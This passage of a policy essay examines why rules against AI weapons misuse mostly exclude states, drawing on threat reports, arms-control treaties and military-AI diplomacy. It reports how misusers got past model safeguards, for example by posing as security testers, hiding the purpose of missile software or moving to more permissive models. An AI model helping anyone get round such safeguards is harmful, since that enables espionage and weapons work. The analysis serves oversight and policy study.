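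A Chinese developer would find it harder than Anthropic did to refuse a military or intelligence customer. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. It is not publicly known how often agencies have used the law to demand something from an AI company.

Beijing discusses its armed forces' use of AI mainly in diplomatic papers. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. In the paper, China urged countries, particularly the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. It also accepted that states would go on developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence. China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 takes broadly the same position and treats AI, outer space and cyberspace as new fields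 for security rules.

In its papers, China does ask governments for restraint in what they do with AI, which is more than the EU did when it left military AI to other bodies of law. But the papers set no limit that an outsider could check, and they are addressed to governments, not to the developers who might refuse a request.

The Chinese military has adopted commercial models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions including the army's Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had published. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, which they intended for intelligence and operational questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce them on copies running on other people's machines. Within days, it announced an exception to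 the ban for US defence agencies and their contractors.

Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology to drive itself in support of combat operations. It also reported that DeepSeek's models appeared in several army procurement notices. These cases concern intelligence, planning and vehicles, and are not evidence that the army uses AI to develop CBRN weapons. They do show that a military can take a civilian model, add its own data and use it outside the public rules, which is the weakness in TC260's exclusion of training data.

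### Who counts as a terrorist or an extremist

China's Counterterrorism Law of 2015 defines terrorism as advocacy or action that uses violence, sabotage or intimidation for political, ideological or other aims. The advocacy or action must also create panic, endanger public safety, harm people or property, or coerce a state body or international organisation. Because it includes advocacy, this definition is broader than the usual American ones. The US statute governing the State Department's annual terrorism reports, for example, defines terrorism as premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants by "subnational groups or clandestine agents".

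The EU's 2017 directive on terrorism defines terrorist offences as certain serious crimes committed with a terrorist aim, such as seriously intimidating a population. These crimes include researching and developing CBRN weapons, so a group with such an aim could commit a terrorist offence by using a model for weapons research, before it had built anything. The directive requires member states to punish public incitement to terrorism, so European terrorism law also covers some speech. The directive excludes the official activities of a state's armed forces insofar as other international law governs them.

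Legal definitions of "extremism" differ more between jurisdictions. The Chinese statute describes it as inciting hatred or discrimination, or advocating violence, by distorting religious teachings or in other ways. A 2017 regulation in Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live, listed signs of extremism, including face coverings, "abnormal" beards and refusing to watch state television. American federal law has no general crime of extremism, and the constitution protects most extreme opinions. The EU has no common criminal definition of it.

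All three would call the Islamic State a terrorist organisation. In the Tsinghua report, the researcher Sun Chenghao describes how supporters of its Afghan branch circulated a video with an AI-generated newsreader after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. The East Turkistan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, is a harder case. China and the UN Security Council list it as terrorist, but the United States took it off one of its lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. China has also applied the label to Uyghur exile organisations that operated openly in Germany.

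The word "terrorist" can even apply to a state actor. In 2019 the United States designated Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the country's armed forces, as a foreign terrorist organisation. An American official could therefore read a rule against helping terrorists as covering the Corps, but an Iranian official would not.

These differences matter a great deal when governments work together to identify dangerous users. Sun proposes that states combine communications metadata, cross-border payments and travel records to find terrorist networks that use AI. A European service that shared such records on "extremists" might help Chinese police find a peaceful dissident. The differences hardly matter for a biology classifier or a gap in the training data, because neither depends on the user's politics.

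### Chinese and foreign explanations

The political scientist Lu Chuanying, who wrote the opening chapter of the Tsinghua report, gives the most careful defence of this emphasis. Lu argues that non-state groups leave others to bear the damage they do, and can avoid being identified because AI-assisted attacks are hard to trace. They also don't fear retaliation in kind, so they may try things that states avoid to protect their interests and reputation. This is a sensible reason to worry about a small group with a pathogen. The contrast with states is weaker for covert operations, because a government that expects to remain unidentified also has less reason to fear retaliation.

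Li Qiang's argument is cruder. Li considers it almost impossible for non-state actors to use advanced AI responsibly, but defines the term so broadly that it includes companies, universities and charities. That definition covers Alibaba, yet Li cites the company's safety measures as good practice. The argument makes sense only if Li means violent and criminal groups.

The evidence on those groups is also thinner than China's emphasis on them might suggest. Sun describes terrorists' use of language models so far as scattered and experimental, mostly for propaganda and recruitment. Xiao concedes that much of the concern about non-state actors comes from analysis of possible risks rather than actual attacks. Both still favour acting early, which is reasonable for CBRN weapons because one successful attack could be catastrophic.

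Foreign analysts attribute this emphasis more to domestic politics. Sheehan and Singer argue that TC260 wrote Framework 2.0 mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. Control over politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and Sheehan and Singer see the party's fear of losing control of information in the framework. Terrorists and extremists were prominent in Chinese security policy long before chatbots. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that China founded with Russia and four Central Asian states in 2001, has opposed terrorism, separatism and extremism from the start. Drafters of an AI text could reuse the terms "terrorism" and "extremism" without a new debate.

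A simpler explanation is that TC260, a standards committee, answers to an internet regulator that has no power over the Central Military Commission. Telling the army which weapons it could design would be far outside the committee's remit. Emphasizing non-state misuse is also useful abroad, since Chinese experts regard it as one of the easier subjects for talks with Washington.

Diplomatic tact is a weaker explanation, because TC260 criticised foreign governments elsewhere in the same documents. In 2024 it warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare" that interferes in other countries' internal affairs. In the 2024 and 2026 editions it accused certain countries of using export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools, an obvious reference to the United States.

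## State-backed misuse and the blurred line between state and non-state users

State-backed groups appear regularly in AI companies' reports on the accounts they have banned, and the companies often struggle to tell whether a user works for a government. Yet many weapons-misuse provisions are based on the assumption that the dangerous user is a beginner, a criminal or a terrorist.

### Espionage and cybercrime

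In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms testing defences. Claude sometimes produced false results, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

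Anthropic's September 2026 report describes further cases. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least eight. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the product no longer recognised it. Microsoft had described the same method of theft in July, which supports part of this account. However, a single French-speaking activist, apparently without any state's help, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations. Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

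The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common state-backed misuse is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, the model's ability to enable the harm, and the actual or potential damage. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The paper acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise, and it includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse. It gives no breakdown by state and non-state users, which would have been the most useful figure for judging whom the rules should cover.

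Google has evidence from beyond its own model because it also investigates break-ins for clients through its security firm, Mandiant. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google judged that the resulting arsenal would have been impractical to manage without AI. It also found that criminals planning a mass attack had a tool for exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped them, because the code had the textbook style typical of AI models and included an invented severity rating. Two editions later, Google reported that by November attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several autonomous agents.

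OpenAI's published cases for 2026 mostly concern scams and propaganda, so they provide little evidence about weapons misuse. They are more useful as examples of how a company identifies a government user.

### The first biological cases

The September 2026 report also includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

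One case began when a classifier blocked a grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. After the company banned the accounts, the operator returned within days and began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

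In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given mostly clerical help with data, study design and writing. A customer of a different reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block the request.

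The last two cases involved toxins, and both researchers worked on state-supported programmes. Their work went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier was meant to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential. A classifier can treat every user alike and still reflect its designers' assumptions about who is dangerous. A novice who asked about the same new toxins might have got the same help, but few novices would know what to ask.

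Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse.

How alarming these cases are depends largely on the scientists' intentions. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That claim goes further than Anthropic's published evidence. Nathan Paxton, writing in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, points out that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. Anthropic had tried to judge intent by combining technical signs, such as whether a pathogen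 could cause a pandemic, with the user's country, institution and any attempt to hide. These are reasonable grounds for an investigation, but a scientist in a country where Claude is not sold has to hide to use it for any purpose, including vaccine work.

Paxton also mentions one case that Google reported in September, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon. That request is much easier to judge than the five research projects in Anthropic's report, and it fits the usual picture of a dangerous user much better.

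### How companies work out who a user is

A provider can see an account's payment details and network address, the languages its user writes in, and every prompt. Investigators compare these with earlier cases and public reporting. For example, Anthropic based its attribution of the Russian operation on a Russian-speaking operator and on methods and targets that matched what others had published about Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

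The best evidence of state involvement often comes from users who carelessly reveal it. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert influence operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), and OpenAI inferred from the reports a large and sustained campaign against critics. The users described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) revealed their security precautions when they asked the model to polish their work reports. One of Anthropic's users disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

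The companies are much less sure in other cases. Anthropic had only medium confidence that a contractor with government clients, rather than the government itself, ran one Chinese surveillance operation. It linked a project on defences against torpedoes to China's arms industry but could not identify the organisation. It attributed the 2025 espionage campaign, the most widely cited case, to a Chinese state-sponsored group without publishing its grounds. The secrecy may be justified, since publishing the clues would show the group what to hide, but it prevents outsiders from checking the attribution.

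Anthropic spent ten days mapping the 2025 campaign, but a classifier has to decide almost immediately whether to block a request. At that point the provider may see only a middleman, such as the relay behind the smallpox-family application, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Hackers who use stolen access keys look like the companies they stole them from.

These methods also detect misuse by rival states more readily than misuse by the United States or its allies. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so any use from those countries breaks its rules, whatever the request. An American virologist could do similar research from an ordinary account without giving investigators that clue. The 30-day search covered only "adversarial" institutions, so it could not have found a worrying project at an allied laboratory.

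US agencies also have contracts with AI companies. Work that a contract permits is not misuse under the company's rules, so a misuse report would omit it even if a Russian agency had lost its account for the same thing. The companies' stated aims also make reports on US agencies less likely. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI says its mission includes disrupting "authoritarian regimes and their proxies".

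The reports do include some countries friendlier to the United States. Google named Saudi Arabia, an American partner, alongside Russia, Iran and China for using AI in propaganda, and Anthropic traced a network of fake news sites to a French advertising agency. But both examples concern influence operations, while the six cases of conventional weapons work that Anthropic described came from China, Russia and Yemen. The reports are not evidence that American agencies misuse commercial models, but they would be unlikely to reveal such misuse if it occurred.

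### Five hard cases

Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, which depends on whether someone acts under a state's lawful authority, is useful for sorting the hard cases. The resolution covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, so applying the definition to hackers extends it beyond its original purpose.

In February 2024 an unknown person published internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking services to the police, intelligence agencies and armed forces. In March 2025 US prosecutors brought criminal charges against eight of its employees and two police officers. They alleged that i-Soon billed Chinese ministries about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Ministries ordered some of the break-ins, but the prosecutors alleged that i-Soon carried out others on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer.

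The definition counts i-Soon's staff as state actors when they carry out a ministry's order that is legal under Chinese law, and as non-state actors when they hack without an order in the hope of selling the data. It is unclear whether a ministry that buys the stolen data afterwards has authorised the theft. A provider would see a technician at a registered security company asking for help with testing a network, the same role that the operators of the 2025 campaign falsely claimed.

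Anthropic was similarly unsure whether a group of Chinese-speaking hackers in Changsha, two of them undergraduates, was working for the state. The group probed foreign government networks and collected material that matched the state's intelligence priorities, but the networks they broke into themselves were all Chinese. One member was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a security company. They may have been contractors, or ambitious students building a portfolio. In Russia, a team developing software for attack drones, probably freelancers, claimed to have money from the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify the claim. Eight of the team's nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work.

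A ransomware gang that a government merely tolerates is a non-state actor, but it can become a state actor for a single job. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that, before 2019, Russian intelligence services had tasked Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group, with attacks and espionage against NATO members. If those orders were lawful in Russia, the group was a state actor while it carried them out and a non-state actor again when it went back to extortion.

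A provider can't see an arrangement like that, but it rarely needs to. A request to build ransomware, for example, is recognisable whoever sends it. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models block such requests automatically.

The researchers in the mosquito-borne virus case, who work at a civilian institute with a military sponsor, would probably count as state actors if a government body had approved their work. They might lose that status if the project were secretly a weapons programme that their country's law forbids, because state actors need lawful authority. The researchers might not know the project's real purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of staff believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

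The provider learned of the military institute only because the grant application mentioned it. If the researchers had asked for help with one experiment at a time, the provider would have seen a series of plausible questions about virology.

The word "lawful" can be hard to apply, as one surveillance case shows. Anthropic banned a consultant who was using Claude to build a phone-monitoring system for Mali's intelligence service. The consultant designed the system to get around a Malian rule that requires a court order for some records. The client was plainly the state, but the work arguably fell outside the state's lawful authority.

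In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them and had acted alone. Ivins died before prosecutors could bring charges, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the question. If the FBI was right, Ivins was a non-state actor even though he worked for the army and had approved access to anthrax.

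A biodefence scientist who intends misuse is the hardest person for a provider to stop. Anthropic argues that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is to reserve them for trusted users, verified partly through their institutions. That would help against anonymous resellers, but the scientist would pass the check easily. The provider would then have to notice a change in the scientist's questions, which would be hard because anthrax is a normal subject in that job.

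Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. One planned missile had an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The company did not name the cell's sponsor, but the Houthi movement has controlled most of northern Yemen for about a decade and has ministries, courts and an army. The United Nations recognises a rival government, so the Houthis and anyone working for them are non-state actors under Resolution 1540, even though they govern more people than many recognised states do. The same test would make Taiwan's armed forces non-state actors, because most governments do not recognise Taiwan, although its armed forces are clearly not a private group.

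A provider cannot see whether a user has legal recognition when a request arrives. In this case, the provider could see that the software was for steering a flying vehicle, and its safeguards blocked many of the requests. The cell got others through by hiding what the software was for.

In these cases, a provider can usually judge what a user is asking for, and sometimes what kind of organisation they belong to, but it often cannot tell whether a government has authorised the work. A rule that depends on government authorisation is therefore much harder to apply than a ban on helping anyone build ransomware or a nerve agent.

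### Whether AI adds less for states

Even if providers could reliably identify state users, there is an argument for concentrating on everyone else. States already have specialists, laboratories and money, so a model that explains virology to a government virologist changes little, but it might take a determined amateur much further. Governments also have more to lose from retaliation. On this view, it makes sense for company and government texts to use definitions that leave out states, because resources are limited.

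Early evidence supported this. Google found that state hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini in 2024 without discovering new techniques, TechTarget reported. In October 2025, OpenAI saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew (2025). Even in September 2026, Anthropic reported that none of the cyber operations it described depended on an entirely new technique.

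Novelty is a poor measure of what a state gains from AI, because an intelligence service whose methods already work benefits from using them more often. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's arithmetic for automation gives a rough idea of the gain. If AI does 80% of the work, each operation needs only a fifth of the previous human effort, so the same staff can run five times as many. At 90%, they can run ten times as many. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign. The true gain was probably less than fivefold to tenfold, because the estimate leaves out other work and the operators had to check the model's false results. Even so, doubling a major intelligence service's output would do more damage than many new amateurs could.

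AI now also helps find previously unknown software flaws. The Changsha group's automated system identified more than a dozen possible ones in a single month, though the group had confirmed only some of them. A state would previously have needed a skilled team to match that output.

In Guru and colleagues' data, more skilled accounts tended to score slightly higher on the rest of the risk scale. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the other components. If AI helped skilled users much less, one might expect them to score lower. This evidence is indirect because the other components also cover intent and damage, but it suggests that skill is a poor basis for deciding which users to worry about.

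A better version of the argument is that AI narrows the gap between states and everyone else. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that Google had warned of attackers with fewer resources gaining reach once associated with nation states. This is a good reason to take criminals and activists more seriously without taking states less seriously, since both can become more capable while the gap shrinks.

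The argument is strongest when a rich state already knows how to make a well-known chemical or biological agent. A model can do little more than save that state's experts time, while a terrorist group that gained the ability to make the agent would be an entirely new danger. The argument is weaker for novel agents. Anthropic says it can no longer rule out that its current models could meaningfully help sophisticated users do dangerous biological research.

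The argument is weakest for poorer states, which do not fit the claim that "states already have experts". Their programmes may have money and a few trained scientists but lack people with practical experience. Anthropic thinks sufficiently advanced models might supply this kind of unwritten knowledge. Such a programme is more skilled than a novice but still needs help. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for moderately resourced state programmes had covered roughly this gap.

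The cases from Yemen and Mali show how a model can fill in for missing staff, though neither involved CBRN weapons. The Yemeni cell divided engineering work among several copies of Claude, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Its test of a guided rocket apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. In Mali, the consultant relied mainly on Claude to engineer a system meant to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned both users, but the cell had already built simulation software that works without Claude, and the Malian system runs on the intelligence service's own computers.

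## Whether treaties and the laws of war already bind states

The main defence of leaving states out of AI rules is that international law already governs them. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act relies on this when it calls international law the more appropriate framework for military AI. The full argument is that international law binds states, covers the same weapons as the AI rules and works well enough, so the AI rules need not repeat it.

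Even if treaties and the laws of war already bind states, it is doubtful that this justifies excluding them from rules against AI weapons misuse. Criminal law in almost every country already forbids terrorists to make nerve agents, as Resolution 1540 requires, yet nobody infers that AI companies can stop blocking terrorists' requests. Safeguards are useful because they act before an attack, while prosecution usually follows one, and this is as good a reason to have them against a government laboratory as against a cult. To justify treating states differently, defenders of the exclusion have to show that international law restrains states better than criminal law restrains terrorists.

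International law binds states, but it reaches AI companies mostly through national legislation. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons require members to forbid work on these weapons in their territory, so a developer could be committing a crime if it knowingly helped a secret weapons programme, but probably not if it never looked at what its military customer was doing.

The laws of war offer limited help because they govern how armed forces fight, for example by forbidding attacks on civilians. Most of them apply only once an armed conflict has begun, years after scientists design the weapons. An important exception is Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Each government does its own review and need not publish it. The United States never joined the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews weapons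 under its own policy.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban applies to these agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a toxin invented by an AI model as fully as it covers anthrax. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) puts the membership at 189 states.

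The ban is less clear about work done on a computer. It covers development but does not mention research, and a ministry that asked a model for new toxins could say it was studying what an enemy might do. Whether that counts as development depends largely on what the ministry meant to do next.

The convention has no inspectors, so nobody is responsible for checking whether members comply. Members promise to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and past programmes, but the promise is political, not legally binding. According to the US State Department's yearly report on compliance with arms control treaties (2025), just over 110 of the 186 members submitted reports in 2024, so about 40% sent nothing.

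A state that suspects another of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council. The Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* records one such complaint, which Russia made in 2022 over a debunked story about Ukrainian bioweapons. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, probably rightly. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation of themselves, however good the evidence.

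Members are trying to improve this. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a working group that has spent four years on proposals, including some on compliance and verification. After its August session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a review conference in 2027. Delegates had made progress on a body to follow scientific developments, which could bring AI into the convention's regular business, but even a good advisory body would not carry out inspections. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that any new measures must cover AI-enabled risks.

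### Chemical weapons

The argument from existing law is stronger for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans a whole class of weapons for its members, and it created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to verify that they comply. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* counts 193 members in December 2025 and reports that the destruction of all declared stockpiles was completed in 2023. Members must declare relevant chemicals and plants every year, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 2024.

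Syria shows how badly inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention can fail. It joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the stockpile it had declared, but the declaration was false. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. In March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than a hundred further sites may have been involved in chemical weapons activity, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The inspectors did later prove that Syria had used the weapons, which no one could have done under the biological treaty.

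AI allows part of chemical weapons development to happen where inspectors do not usually look. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, reported that they had taken a model meant to avoid toxic molecules and made it seek them instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Someone must still make and test the substance to produce a weapon, and the OPCW might notice that. The design stage requires no declared chemical or plant, but a safeguard in the model could interrupt it.

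The inspectors also need money. Koblentz reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes reported limits on funding for two international agencies. A government that relies on treaties to justify an exemption from AI rules has a particular reason to keep paying to enforce those treaties.

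The OPCW counters terrorism partly by regulating states, which most AI rules exempt. In a 2001 decision, which OPCW (2026) still follows, its Executive Council held that full implementation of the convention is "in itself a contribution to global anti-terrorist efforts". If states declare and destroy their weapons, terrorists have less to steal or buy. The same reasoning would support including government laboratories in AI rules even if terrorists were the only worry.

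### What the United States alleges, and how the accused answer

The table compares the State Department's biological findings for 2024, published in April 2025, with the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026, excerpted in NIPP's *Documentation* (2026). The answers come from the State Department's account of each country's reports and from the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

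| State | Biological finding, 2025 | Threat assessment, 2026 | The state's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive programme, in violation of the convention | Used Novichok nerve agents in two assassination attempts since 2018, and chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022 | "Nothing new to declare" on biodefence |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme, in violation | Keeps chemical weapons and may use them in a conflict | Nothing relevant to report in 1990, and no report since |
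| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Was breaching the chemical convention before the war of 2026 | No biodefence programme, only some defensive studies |
| China | Did research with possible weapons uses, and has not shown that it eliminated a past programme | Probably has chemical and biological capabilities that threaten US and allied forces | Complies with the chemical convention, and dismantled a small former chemical programme |

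The State Department's findings are one government's judgements about its rivals, and much of the evidence is secret. The department does distinguish between degrees of certainty, finding violations by Russia and North Korea but only grounds for concern about Iran and China. It defines a biological warfare programme as an effort that a country's leadership has approved, so a rogue scientist's work would not count.

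The evidence of actual use is firmest against Russia. Russia Matters' *US Intel on Russia* (2026) compares successive threat assessments, in which reported chemical attacks in Ukraine rose from "hundreds" to "thousands". The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* refers to Russia's "habitual use of prohibited chemicals". OPCW laboratories have found the riot-control agent CS in samples from the front, without assigning blame. The convention forbids using CS as a method of warfare, but armies can use it without AI.

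Russia responds with accusations of its own. According to the state broadcaster Vesti, General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, said in June 2026 that documents released by the US director of national intelligence proved that Ukraine had breached the biological convention. He promised to raise the matter in international forums. Because the convention has no inspectors, Russia can keep making such claims and dismissing American ones.

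China's answer on chemical weapons has more evidence to support it. The Arms Control Association mentions more than 500 OPCW inspections in China. But UNODA describes the 500th, in 2024, as an industry inspection, and such inspections check that civilian plants are not diverting chemicals. The State Department is worried about a military institute studying marine toxins, and industry inspections reveal little about that.

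The State Department also assesses that China is probably able to use publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. The US government thus regards a state's use of such tools as a weapons risk, at least when the state is a rival. Yet in its rules on AI misuse, it seldom asks developers to plan for misuse by states.

### Nuclear weapons

The claim that states are already bound is only partly true for nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they have no deadline and may keep and improve their weapons in the meantime. The other members gave up the right to make nuclear weapons, and international inspectors track their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea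 announced its withdrawal in 2003.

A French laboratory that used a model to refine a warhead would therefore not violate this treaty. An AI rule that prohibited this would go further than international law, which is a respectable reason to exempt French warheads from the rule. But the exemption can't be justified on the grounds that existing law already prohibits the work.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, and the ban is broad enough to cover help through software. If the United States gave a non-nuclear ally an AI model that could design a working warhead, it might breach the treaty even if it supplied no uranium. Inspectors would struggle to detect this because they mainly track nuclear material.

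The wider system is also weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed, the third in a row to do so (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*). The treaty still binds its members, but governments have found it hard to agree on anything further. *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the loss of the trained staff and working relationships that governments need before they can negotiate.

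### Cyber weapons

No treaty bans states from developing or holding cyber weapons, so excluding states from AI rules leaves the largest gap in this area. A ban would be hard to write and verify, because a security firm may test a hospital's defenses with the same program an attacker uses to break in, and inspectors cannot count copies of software as they count missiles.

Some general law applies to the use of these weapons. The UN Charter forbids force between states, which would probably cover a cyber operation that derailed trains and killed passengers. In wartime, an army may not attack a civilian hospital, whether with a bomb or by computer. But most state hacking is espionage, theft or preparation for a later attack. International law has no general ban on spying, and governments disagree about whether merely breaking into a foreign network violates sovereignty. Britain said in 2018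 that no specific rule prohibits such intrusions on that ground, while France considers them a violation.

In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not intentionally damage other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime, and the General Assembly asked states to be guided by the group's report. The UN convention on cybercrime, adopted in 2024, is a binding text, but it deals mainly with prosecuting individuals and does not ban governments from hacking.

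State practice suggests that these limits are weak. In their 2026 assessment, US intelligence agencies called China the most active cyber threat to American networks and estimated that North Korea steals at least $1 billion in cryptocurrency and other assets each year to fund its weapons programmes. North Korean hackers also spy to fill gaps in those programmes. A rule that stopped AI-assisted hacking could therefore also slow North Korea's nuclear programme.

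### Diplomacy on military AI

Governments have been discussing military AI since well before the current models. The talks on autonomous weapons, held under a UN convention on conventional arms, concern systems that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A defender of the exclusion could point to government talks as the place where the missing rules will appear, but the autonomous weapons talks do not cover a model that helps a chemist in a laboratory, because such a model selects no targets.

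A broader series of conferences on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, participants produced a more detailed text, which China did not endorse. It mostly concerned human responsibility, testing and training, but it also stressed the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction "by state and non-state actors". That passage is the clearest response in the military talks to the complaint that rules against AI weapons misuse overlook states.

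However, the Seoul text is not binding. "Proliferation" also normally means the spread of weapons to new owners, so a nuclear power improving its own warheads would not obviously be proliferating. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the closing document, and the United States and China did not sign.

More than 50 states support the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, but China and Russia do not. Its signatories promise to review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch it off. The wording is general enough to include tools for attacking networks, so an army could keep every promise while using a well-tested hacking tool with a trained operator, as long as its lawyers approved the tool. An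 early draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from the final version.

In December 2024, a UN General Assembly resolution affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain throughout its life cycle. A second resolution a year later arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. The Assembly also adopted a resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems, although the United States and Russia voted against it. Like the 2024 US-Chinese statement on nuclear decisions, it addresses control over launching nuclear weapons and does not cover the use of AI to design them.

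The phrase "throughout its life cycle" helps a little because it covers early stages such as design. But existing law has no ban on cyber weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and applying existing law to AI wouldn't add either.

### Secrecy, deterrence and dangerous research

Defenders of the exclusion can also appeal to the need for secrecy. A report on how a military laboratory uses a model could reveal to an enemy which diseases the country's own soldiers are not protected against, so publishing it would be foolish. But governments already let outsiders into sensitive places under agreed limits. OPCW inspectors can work under "managed access", in which the host may cover equipment or restrict which rooms they enter, provided it finds another way to answer their questions. Secrecy is a reason to choose the overseer carefully and keep most of the findings confidential,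 but not to exempt an agency from oversight.

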